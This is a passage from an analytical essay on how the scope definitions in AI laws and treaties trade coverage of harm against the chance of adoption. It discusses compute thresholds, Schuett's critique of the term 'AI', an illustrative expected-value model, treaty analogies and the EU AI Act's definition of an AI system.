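# How the breadth of definitions in AI rules trades coverage against political agreement

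## What the scope definition of an AI law does

Every law or treaty on artificial intelligence has a scope definition, which determines the systems, models, companies or uses its duties apply to. A broader definition covers more of what could cause harm, but it also creates more opponents and makes the law or treaty harder to adopt.

Suppose a language model was trained with 5×10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point). Total training FLOP is a rough gauge of a model's capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, so the developer must look for those dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at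 10^26 FLOP, so the same model is not a "frontier model" under that law and its developer has none of the duties that go with the term.

### Whom a rule binds and what it demands

A rule's scope definition determines whom it binds, and a separate part sets out what they must do. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, who must obey it, where it applies and when it starts to apply. Most disputes over AI laws concern what they regulate and who must obey them.

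Politicians fight over a bill's scope separately from its duties because a company outside the scope has little reason to care how heavy the duties are. A drafter who cannot persuade an opponent to accept an audit can sometimes define that opponent out of the bill and leave the audit requirement unchanged. Sponsors are open about narrowing scope. After the governor vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, State senator Scott Wiener said SB 53 would bind only "a small number of well-resourced companies". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin similarly praising the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, for targeting "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft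 federal bill that leaves out most deployers, the businesses that use other firms' models.

Narrow scope had not moved the federal bills far by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A narrow scope is a bigger drawback when a bill also displaces other law, because states might then be unable to cover what the federal text leaves out. The Great American AI Act, the wider draft that includes the FRONTIER Act, has language that could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

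Drafters also copy definitions of AI from one text to the next, beyond the political bargains that produced them. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, traces nearly every legal definition of AI to one of four sources: a US defence act of 2018, a 2019 recommendation of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), a US bill of 2019 on automated decisions, and the EU's category of general-purpose AI. When drafters copy the wording, they can leave out the companion terms that limited its reach, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision".

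### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and proxies

Banking law shows how a scope definition can cover too much or too little. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important and gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. This threshold is over-inclusive if it covers a cautious bank with $260 billion that does not pose the risk the rule is about, and under-inclusive if it misses a reckless bank with $200 billion that does pose it. Silicon Valley Bank held a little over $200 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the US authorities used their systemic-risk powers to protect its depositors.

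The asset total is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger itself. AI laws use training compute and company revenue in the same way. Any proxy produces both errors because it tracks danger imperfectly. If AI models were plotted on a chart with compute on the horizontal axis and danger on the vertical, the dots would form a cloud rather than a clean rising curve, so any compute threshold would miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would cover more of both, and raising it would cover fewer of both. Even with a perfect proxy, two models that differ only slightly in danger could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because risk rises gradually and a threshold is a sharp cutoff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested around the time of the SB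 1047 veto, makes this point about thresholds in general.

A scope definition matters to the public because of its coverage, which is the share of the harm the rule is meant to prevent that comes from things inside the definition. The number of models or firms included can be a misleading guide to coverage. A law that binds only five companies has higher coverage than one that binds fifty thousand others if those five account for most of the danger.

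Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give an example of each error for compute thresholds. A threshold misses bots that run on modest hardware and spread misinformation, and it could cover climate models, which need a lot of computing but pose no threat. The climate example applies only to a law that uses compute alone. The EU and California also require a model to have general abilities, so neither one's law covers a model that only simulates climate.

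Proxies also change what people build. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA (gene splicing). Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can yield the same commercially useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. A definition that seemed well drawn when the law passed lost coverage because producers could see what it targeted and avoid it.

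### Five things a definition can attach to

A legislator can define the scope of an AI law by technique, model, system, company or use, and each choice has its own problems.

A technique is a method of building software, such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a developer used it. But the technique alone is weak evidence of danger, since the same method can train both a robot and a board-game program. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a list of techniques in an annex, and *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* (2023) notes that proposed amendments to delete it soon followed.

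A model is the trained network, before anyone builds a product around it. Laws mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on the public only after release. This timing matters because a duty to take care during training is hard to impose on a developer who learns only afterward that it applied.

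Wang and colleagues still think the model is usually the wrong target. One general-purpose model can screen tenants, draft contracts and write children's stories, and the concerns these uses raise have little in common. The uses share technical features, such as size and compute, but Wang and colleagues describe rules built on those features as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They accept technical proxies as a last resort, when a rule about conduct would be impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the harm done. The disasters that the frontier bills address might meet these conditions. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

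A system is a model plus whatever surrounds it, such as the software that lets it use tools, the router that chooses between models, and the safety filters. Adams and colleagues observe that SB 53 covers large models such as GPT-4, but perhaps not all the surrounding components of a product such as ChatGPT, or a group of small models that together do what a large one can. The legal term "AI system" has the opposite problem of covering too much. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* notes that search-box autofill and GPT-4 are both technically AI systems.

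Company tests set a law's scope by characteristics of the developer. The FRONTIER Act would place a frontier developer in its "large" tier at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending, and in its "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. Bommasani and colleagues warn against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model (their example is China's DeepSeek) while a large company in another industry may only be trying AI out. The FRONTIER Act's AI spending thresholds keep out the large company that is only experimenting, but they do less to ensure coverage of small firms with influential models.

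A definition by use covers what somebody does with the technology, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Wang and colleagues prefer such definitions as the general rule. They remain applicable as technology changes, since a law on hiring can cover whatever software an employer uses. Their weakness is that they apply only once the use occurs, so a law on hiring tools does not cover a model that somebody steals before its release.

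Most laws combine several of these elements. SB 53 starts with a model, then covers the company that trained it, and uses a revenue test to decide whether the heavier duties apply. How the drafter joins the elements matters as much as which ones the drafter chooses. Joining them with "and" narrows the scope, which reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, while joining them with "or" has the opposite effect.

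### Schuett's case against the term "AI"

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, asks whether a law should use the words "artificial intelligence" to set its scope at all, and answers no. He first posted the paper in 2019 and later revised it to take in the Commission's 2021 proposal. It begins with six requirements for a legal definition, which he derives from EU and US law and from good drafting practice:

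- It must not be over-inclusive. In the EU this follows from proportionality, the principle that a law may go no further than its aim requires.
- It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve its aim.
- It must be precise, so that people can tell whether a given case falls under it. EU law calls this legal certainty, and US courts can strike down a statute that is too vague.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
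- It should be practicable: officials and courts should be able to apply it with little effort and the information they usually have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Schuett then tests existing definitions of AI against the listed requirements. He finds them over-inclusive, because a system that achieves goals may be a harmless game-playing program. Some are also under-inclusive. If AI means a machine that succeeds at its goals, the definition excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably spot pedestrians, even though that is the car most in need of regulation. The definitions are imprecise because they explain "intelligence" through human intelligence, which has no generally accepted definition. He considers their understandability and practicability debatable, and finds that they meet only the flexibility requirement. He thinks better drafting would not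 help much, since the term "AI" will always cover systems with very different risks.

His solution is to start from the risk and name the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause it, such as acting physically on the world. He would combine these in a rule, for example one covering police use of facial recognition systems based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

By Schuett's own scoring, the remedy is only partial. Definitions by technique and by capability are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, while definitions by application avoid over-inclusion but still miss some systems that should be covered. The remedy clearly improves precision and ease of use. It is harder to apply to very general systems, which have no defining application, so Schuett relies on capabilities for those. He proposes "recursive self-improvement", which he defines as an agent's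 ability to improve its own performance iteratively. Read literally, that definition would also cover a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

The main argument for a general term is that a legislature that wants one statute for hiring software, medical devices and products not yet invented cannot list every risk beforehand. The Law Society of Ireland describes the AI Act as a balance between legal certainty and leeway for technology that lawmakers could not foresee. Schuett responds that the AI Act, at least as the Commission proposed it, does not really rely on the term. He calls the term an "empty shell", with the substance in the annexes that list techniques and high-risk applications. Adams and colleagues find something similar across many laws, where the terms used alongside "AI" often determine what the law covers. They also take Schuett's argument further, suggesting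 that a law about discrimination or unsafe products may not need to mention AI at all, though they accept that a definition is unavoidable in many contexts.

Schuett is right that most of the sorting happens outside the general definition of AI, but that definition still matters for simple programs, because someone has to decide whether they count as AI. A tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the AI Act only if it is an "AI system". If it is ordinary software, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply, even if the outcome for applicants is the same.

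The table lists the main laws, bills and talks in which legislators and diplomats have faced these choices. The AI Act's dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Instrument | Date | What the definition attaches to | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Use: the purpose for which someone holds a toxic chemical | In force since 1997 |
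| UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Since 2014 | System: a weapon, by its degree of autonomy | No treaty yet |
| New York City Local Law 144 | 2021 | Use: automated tools in hiring and promotion | City has enforced it since July 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Model: 10^26 FLOP | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Use: systems behind consequential decisions | Legislature postponed its start in 2025 |
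| EU AI Act | July 2024 | System, sorted by use; general-purpose model, sorted by capability with compute as proxy | EU amended it in 2026; applies in part, fully from August 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Model: compute and training cost | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | System: by use and by compute | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Model above 10^26 FLOP, then company by revenue | In force since January 2026 |
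| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Frontier model and its developer | Governor signed it in December 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | July 2026 | Model above 10^26 FLOP, then company by revenue and AI spending | Had not reached the House floor by mid-September 2026 |

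## A simple model of the trade between coverage and agreement

A first comparison between a broad bill and a narrow one needs only three numbers for each: its coverage, s; the strength of its duties, d, meaning the share of the covered harm that those duties would prevent; and the chance that the legislature adopts it, p. Once in force, the law prevents s·d of the harm, so the expected value of proposing it is p·s·d. A sponsor cannot easily raise all three together, because p falls when wider coverage creates more opponents or heavier duties make each opponent more determined.

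The numbers in the table are invented, and so are those in the variations on it further down.

| Bill | Chance of adoption (p) | Coverage (s) | Strength of duties (d) | Expected value (p·s·d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Narrow | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Broad with light duties | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.108 |
| Narrow, once its coverage has fallen | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

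If enacted, the broad law would prevent 45% of the harm and the narrow one only 25%. But the narrow bill is so much more likely to pass that its expected value is almost twice as high. Lightening the broad bill's duties raises its expected value less than narrowing its definition does. Even if the lighter version were certain to pass, its expected value would be 0.18, barely more than the narrow bill's.

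Other numbers could reverse that ranking, and it is not obvious which are more realistic. Even light duties create opponents, because every firm in scope must work out what the law requires and may fear heavier duties later. But a narrow bill puts the whole burden on a few firms, which may be the ones with the most lobbyists.

The model does not count over-inclusion itself as a harm. A harmless product inside a broad definition lowers the bill's value only if its maker's opposition lowers p. Anyone who considers needless compliance a serious burden can subtract it separately, which would favour narrow bills somewhat.

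### How much coverage a sponsor can give up

If two bills have the same duties, d cancels out of the comparison. The narrow bill is then worth more only while

s_narrow / s_broad > p_broad / p_narrow

With the table's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and 29% of the broad bill's coverage is about 0.26. A sponsor who starts from the broad bill can therefore give up around 70% of its coverage and still do better. The bill in the table's last row has coverage below 0.26, so the broad bill beats it. To beat the broad bill with light duties, the narrow bill needs coverage of about 0.31.

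The result depends heavily on the broad bill's chance of passing. If that chance were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the narrow bill would need coverage of about 0.64 to match the broad one, which is more than it has. Nobody can observe these chances directly, and the people who estimate them have a stake in the answer. Opponents gain by making a broad bill look hopeless, and a sponsor who has already given up the broad definition has reason to agree with them.

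### Decay and displacement

A law's coverage can fall while its text stays the same. One cause is decay, in which technology changes and more of the danger comes from things the definition never covered. For example, developers may learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the narrow law's coverage starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a fifth each year, while the broad law's coverage holds steady. In the fourth year, the narrow bill's expected protection for that year falls just below the broad bill's. Its cumulative expected protection stays ahead through the eighth year, though, because it provided more in the early years. A sponsor can tolerate fast decay if they expect to revise the law within a few years, but not if they expect the text to stand for decades.

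The other cause is displacement, where the law prompts people to move their activity outside the definition. The seed producers who switched from gene splicing to radiation did this, and so did the superpowers when SALT I, a 1972 arms agreement, froze one class of missile launcher but allowed another to grow. If a share m of the covered activity leaves, coverage drops from s to s·(1−m). The narrow bill in the table can lose almost half its covered activity this way before the broad bill overtakes it.

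Displacement also means that heavier duties can reduce coverage after adoption, since they give people more reason to leave. Suppose the legislature raises the narrow law's d from 0.5 to 0.8 and two-fifths of the covered activity moves out in response, reducing coverage from 0.5 to 0.3. The law then prevents 0.3×0.8 = 24% of the harm, slightly less than the 25% it prevented before. A broad definition loses less coverage this way because it leaves fewer uncovered alternatives.

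### What a first law does to a second

A narrow law can make a wider one easier to pass later, because officials gain staff and experience and the firms it already covers have an interest in seeing their rivals regulated too. It can also lead to lock-in, where a wider law becomes harder to pass, if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem or if the narrow law stops other governments from acting.

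In the model, starting with the narrow bill can be better even with lock-in, where passing it rules out any second law. Suppose there are two attempts, and if the first fails, the broad bill passes on the second with chance q. Expected protection is 0.7×0.25 + 0.3×q×0.45 for a sponsor who starts narrow and 0.2×0.45 + 0.8×q×0.45 for one who starts broad. The two are equal when q is about 0.38, so starting narrow is better unless the broad bill's chance of passing nearly doubles from 0.2 after a failure. A disaster might raise it that much, but a sponsor who started broad for that reason would be gambling that one occurs.

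But if the narrow law's coverage decays to 0.2 and lock-in prevents anyone from replacing it, starting broad is better at every value of q.

The evidence on whether first agreements help or hinder later ones comes mostly from treaties, where "breadth" means the number of member states rather than the range of things covered. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states cooperate less deeply in their initial trade agreements because their preferences differ more. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* is a theoretical paper in which a small founding group can grow large over time. Both papers give some support to starting small, though adding a country to a treaty differs from adding a class of AI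 system to a statute because the country chooses to join.

### Shallow treaties and deep ones

Research on treaties is more useful for understanding what d means. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who had observed that states mostly obey treaties, even with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states choose treaties that are easy for them to keep.

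By that measure, a duty to do what companies already do has a d close to zero, however many companies it covers. The selection effect also applies to coverage. Opponents may accept a narrow bill because they expect its definition to miss their next product, so a high p can be a sign that s will fall.

Enforcement limits how large d can be. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

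A rule's success also depends on what it applies to. From 1954 to 1978, limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Officials could bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. A proxy that inspectors can check may therefore be worth some lost coverage, because it raises d.

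According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, the economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that wider membership would force shallower commitments, so environmental agreements would have either many signatories promising very little or a few promising a lot. Downs and colleagues raise the same possibility but write that they "do not know" whether the trade-off is real. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the usual picture is too simple because depth has several dimensions. So does d in the model, since a law can demand strict tests but have weak penalties, and an opponent may care about only one of these.

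Where the trade-off exists, the shallow option is sometimes better. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a formula for a group of keen countries that could attract reluctant ones by asking less of everybody. In an invented example, each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every other member, and cutting x units costs the country x²/2. If ten keen countries cut 6 units each, each gains 9×6 − 18 = 36. If they lower the cut to 3 units and five reluctant countries join, each keen country gains 14×3 − 4.5 = 37.5. If only four join, each keen country gains 34.5, so the deeper treaty is better.

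Harstad also explains a stronger result, under the heading "modesty may pay". Each country decides whether to join, and members set their cuts by giving a weight w to one another's gains. Only three countries find it worthwhile to join at full weight (w = 1), but up to 21 do at a weight of 0.1. Each member's cut is proportional to w times the number of other members, so it is the same in both cases (1×2 and 0.1×20). Shallow bargaining can therefore attract seven times as many members without reducing each member's cut. The result fails when there are too few relevant countries to add, or when many would have joined a demanding treaty anyway. It does fit the broad pattern of climate diplomacy, in which 37 countries took on binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol and 195 signed the Paris Agreement with pledges they set themselves.

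A company cannot decline to join a domestic law, so Harstad's membership result applies only loosely, to the votes a sponsor needs. The simpler lesson applies better. Whether to weaken duties for the sake of breadth depends on how much coverage that adds.

### Different duties for different members

The choice between a narrow agreement and a shallow one arises partly from requiring the same of every member. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off arises in earlier models because every member has to adopt an identical policy, so a reluctant member lowers the common standard. If the treaty can set a separate level for each state, the keen states have no reason to pollute more when a reluctant one joins.

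His numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. Adding the fifth reduces it to about 2.2, although the fifth still emits 1.34. Three of the first four now emit 0.11 each instead of 0.33, because the fifth state's reductions give them something in return. The other, which proposes the treaty, takes part of the gain for itself and emits slightly more than it did under the smaller treaty.

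For an AI bill, the equivalent is a set of tiers, as in SB 53's heavier duties for large developers. Suppose the narrow bill, with coverage of 0.5 and duties of 0.5, gains an outer tier that covers another 0.4 of the harm with duties of only 0.1, perhaps a requirement to report incidents. If adopted, this tiered bill would prevent 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 of the harm. It beats the narrow bill as long as its chance of adoption, p, stays above about 0.6, so the outer tier is worth adding if it lowers p by less than ten percentage points.

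This solution has limits. Gilligan's reluctant state signs partly because the others cut their pollution in exchange, and a company that accepts a new law gets much less from its competitors' compliance. His model also requires every invited state to accept before the treaty takes effect, so no state can refuse and still benefit from the others' efforts. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, find that tailoring separate agreements to states multiplies the work of negotiating, though offering all states the same agreement wastes incentives on some of them.

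A related approach divides the problem instead of the members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommends separate but linked agreements on individual greenhouse gases. The AI counterpart would be several bills, each with a definition suited to one risk, so that a dispute over hiring software would not have to block the rules on dangerous models.

### Majority votes and consensus

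The voting rule affects how p falls as coverage rises. Suppose five governments are negotiating, and the widest coverage each will accept is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Under majority voting the sponsor needs three of them, and the widest text that three will accept has coverage of 0.5. Under consensus the sponsor needs all five, so coverage can be no wider than 0.1, even if the other four governments become willing to accept more. If the most reluctant government will accept no treaty at all, consensus produces no treaty.

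Under consensus, therefore, p may stay high until the text reaches the most reluctant party's limit, then it drops to zero. In a legislature the decline is usually gentler, because a sponsor can lose some votes and still win, but some people, such as a governor with a veto, can block a bill alone. In general, the breadth of a text depends on the most reluctant party whose consent the procedure requires.

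The two systems also differ in whether the losers are bound. Gilligan points out that a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law, while a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign. States that are tired of a holdout can leave the consensus forum and conclude a treaty among themselves, but the new treaty doesn't cover the holdout's conduct. Little coverage is lost if the holdout accounts for little of the regulated activity. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals.

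The most reluctant party can also demand weaker duties instead of narrower coverage. Downs and colleagues describe how the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they call it "an embarrassing failure". But Barrett's theoretical work in *Consensus Treaties* (2002) finds that countries often do better with a modest treaty that all of them join than with a demanding one that only some join, if the usual assumption about rationality is relaxed somewhat.

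Negotiators can also reverse a rule that requires everyone's consent. Under the old world trade system, either party to a dispute could block a ruling by withholding its consent. Since the World Trade Organization replaced that system, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it, so the party that most wants the ruling can keep it in place alone. A drafter could similarly let a definition widen automatically unless all parties object, but the reluctant ones would have to agree to that clause at the start.

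### Vague words and the courts

A sponsor can sometimes avoid choosing between broad and narrow by using words that each side reads differently. Suppose a vague bill has a 0.5 chance of passing, with duties of 0.5. A court will later read it either broadly, with coverage of 0.9, or narrowly, with coverage of 0.3. This bill beats the plain narrow one only if the broad reading has more than a two-in-three chance in court. Supporters may believe that it does while opponents are confident that it doesn't, so the bill can win a majority because the two sides expect different rulings.

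Legal theorists call a precise provision a rule and an open-ended one a standard. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991), a police officer who must ticket anyone driving above 55 miles an hour applies a rule, while one told to "ensure safe driving" applies something much closer to a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act and a standard gets its content afterwards. This distinction is separate from whether a law is simple or complicated. A compute threshold is short and precise, while a definition of AI can run to a paragraph and still leave a judge to decide what it covers.

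Settling the content beforehand takes work, which is worthwhile when the same question will come up thousands of times. Leaving the content open shifts that work from the legislature to every firm that has to guess. *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) notes that a court or agency determines what a standard implies for a given act "only after the fact". Until then, some firms will comply needlessly and others will wait, so d is probably lower in the early years than the text suggests.

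Precision can also cause errors. Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. If officers could waive the age whenever it gave the wrong result, it would be only a rule of thumb. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in a case nobody imagined when it was written, and this is a particular risk with AI.

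Officials sometimes correct such errors, but more readily when a rule covers too much than when it covers too little. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "no dogs allowed" rule. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a small liberty, while stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs looks more like making a new one. Similarly, officials applying an AI law can more easily excuse a harmless system inside a broad definition than reach a dangerous one outside a narrow definition. This favors broad definitions, and p·s·d leaves it out. It may win few votes, though, because a company has little reason to trust in leniency that nobody has promised. Schauer adds that the asymmetry rests on the debatable view that officials do more harm by wrongly using their power than by wrongly holding back.

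## The definition of an AI system in European law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, began with a very broad definition. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system as software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, provided its developers used at least one technique from a list. That list, in the European Commission's Annex I, had three entries:

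- machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that reason from facts a specialist has encoded
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

According to slides by Scalzo, a Commission official, the definition was meant to cover all AI, including older rule-based systems and techniques not yet developed. Its list of techniques was supposed to provide legal certainty, and the Commission could update it without a new law. The breadth was partly deliberate because a second filter followed. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) calls the design a hybrid that combines a broad definition of AI with defined categories of use.

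### The objection from member states

The third entry caused most of the trouble, since much ordinary software uses statistics. The Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) collects written comments from seventeen member states, ten of which thought or feared that the definition was too broad. Austria wrote that it would classify "almost any modern software code as an AI application". Slovakia asked for a single practical example of a true AI system that used only the techniques in the third entry. Portugal found the definition circular, because the Act defined artificial intelligence by pointing to the annex, which was itself presented as a list of artificial intelligence techniques. Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) also found the proposal too broad, objecting in *How VADER is your AI?* that it covered all of optimisation, including mathematical work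 from outside computing.

Some governments were also protecting their own agencies. Sweden warned that the definition, combined with the Act's list of high-risk uses, would cover "simple" police information systems that run on fixed rules written by people. Belgium was worried about search engines and risk-assessment tools that its police already used.

Austria was right that a sales spreadsheet could count as AI, but this mattered less than it sounds because the Act would have imposed duties only if someone used the spreadsheet for a regulated purpose. The Netherlands made the stronger objection that a broad definition combined with broad high-risk categories could burden small firms whose algorithms posed little risk. Sweden's complaint concerned simple tools in high-risk uses, where a narrower definition reduces coverage.

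### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The Council of the EU, in which member states' governments negotiate, responded by removing the third entry. Its compromise text (Council of the EU, 2022) covered only systems developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from "more classical software systems". It also required a system to have some autonomy, as Denmark had asked, and to "infer" how to reach its objectives. An earlier draft had required "a certain level" of autonomy. The Council changed this to "elements" of autonomy to be more precise, though neither phrase sets a measurable minimum.

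The narrower text won the support of governments, whose ambassadors approved it unanimously in November 2022 and whose ministers adopted it the following month. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called the focused definition "highly positive" in its *Statement on Potential AI Act General Approach*, but remained "gravely troubled" by the direction of the Act as a whole.

In June 2023, the European Parliament left techniques out of the definition and adopted wording close to the OECD's 2019 recommendation, which describes a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy. Portugal had argued in 2021 for a definition compatible with other international texts, to make cooperation between countries easier. The OECD then revised its wording, as part of a wider effort that Adams and colleagues attribute to the release of ChatGPT and other generative models. The revision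 added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed a system's objectives to be implicit as well as explicit. Article 3(1) of the final Act follows the revised version closely.

The final text is therefore broader than the Council's in one respect. It moves the two remaining techniques, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, out of the definition and into recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble, which states that the techniques enabling inference "include" them. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Statistical methods are neither on a list of covered techniques nor clearly excluded, so the dispute of 2021 is now about what it means for a system to "infer".

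### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the article into seven elements, most of which exclude very little.

| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum or biological computers | Almost nothing that computes |
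| Varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human control | Fully manual systems |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Optional, because the Act uses the word "may" | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer encoded or that its behaviour reveals | Very little |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Derives outputs, and usually its own model, through AI techniques | Software that only executes rules written by people |
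| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Little, since ordinary software produces these too |
| Influence on an environment | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Passive systems |

The definition requires "varying levels of autonomy", but a system doesn't have to act without supervision to qualify. A person can type in every input, as long as the system produces an output that nobody exactly specified. The system also doesn't have to act on that output. A hiring tool that recommends candidates to a manager has enough autonomy even if the manager makes every decision. The Commission treats the ability to infer as the source of a system's autonomy, so the autonomy requirement rarely excludes a system that meets the inference requirement. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, the main dispute is how much human control remains.

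Whether software counts as an AI system depends mostly on the word "infers", which covers two stages. A system in use infers when it produces an output from an input. A system being built infers when it derives a model or algorithm from data, and the Commission emphasises this stage. For example, a spam filter has inferred how to classify new messages if software worked out which features indicate spam from thousands of emails labelled by people. A filter that blocks every email containing the word "lottery" because a programmer wrote that instruction is only carrying out a rule.

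Recital 12 counts logic- and knowledge-based systems as AI but excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". An expert system could fit either description. In an early diagnostic program, for example, doctors supplied the medical rules, and the program combined them to reach a conclusion about a patient.

### The Commission's guidelines of 2025

The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. The European Commission released a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the guidelines in July. They place four groups of systems outside the definition:

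- Basic data processing, such as a database query that finds last month's customers, or a dashboard that charts sales by region.
- Classical heuristics, which are problem-solving shortcuts written by people. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position by a fixed formula.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.
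- Systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation. One example is a machine-learning model that approximates the physics of clouds inside a conventional weather simulation.

The guidelines' examples are easier to follow than the reasons for them. The guidelines treat long use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. They also exclude any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically relies on machine learning. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that a method's age should be irrelevant, and calls the appeal to performance strange. Read literally, the performance test would exclude an elaborate neural network that predicts no better than taking an average. Schuett's unreliable self-driving car would escape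 regulation in the same way.

The guidelines are also inconsistent about search, the technique of working through many possible solutions. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based approaches that make a system AI, which restores part of the entry that the Council deleted in 2022. But they later exclude the chess program, which works by search. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, argues that the examples follow no obvious logic and magnify recital 12's contradictions about human-written rules.

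The Commission concedes that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible and that each system needs its own assessment, so the definition is a standard rather than a rule. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 3(1) means.

### A credit score from logistic regression

Logistic regression is a statistical method that turns a few facts about a case into a probability. Suppose a bank uses it to estimate the chance p that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The bank knows the share of available credit the applicant has used (u), the number of payments missed in the past year (m) and the years spent as a customer (y). Software fits a weight for each fact to the bank's records of past loans and produces this invented formula:

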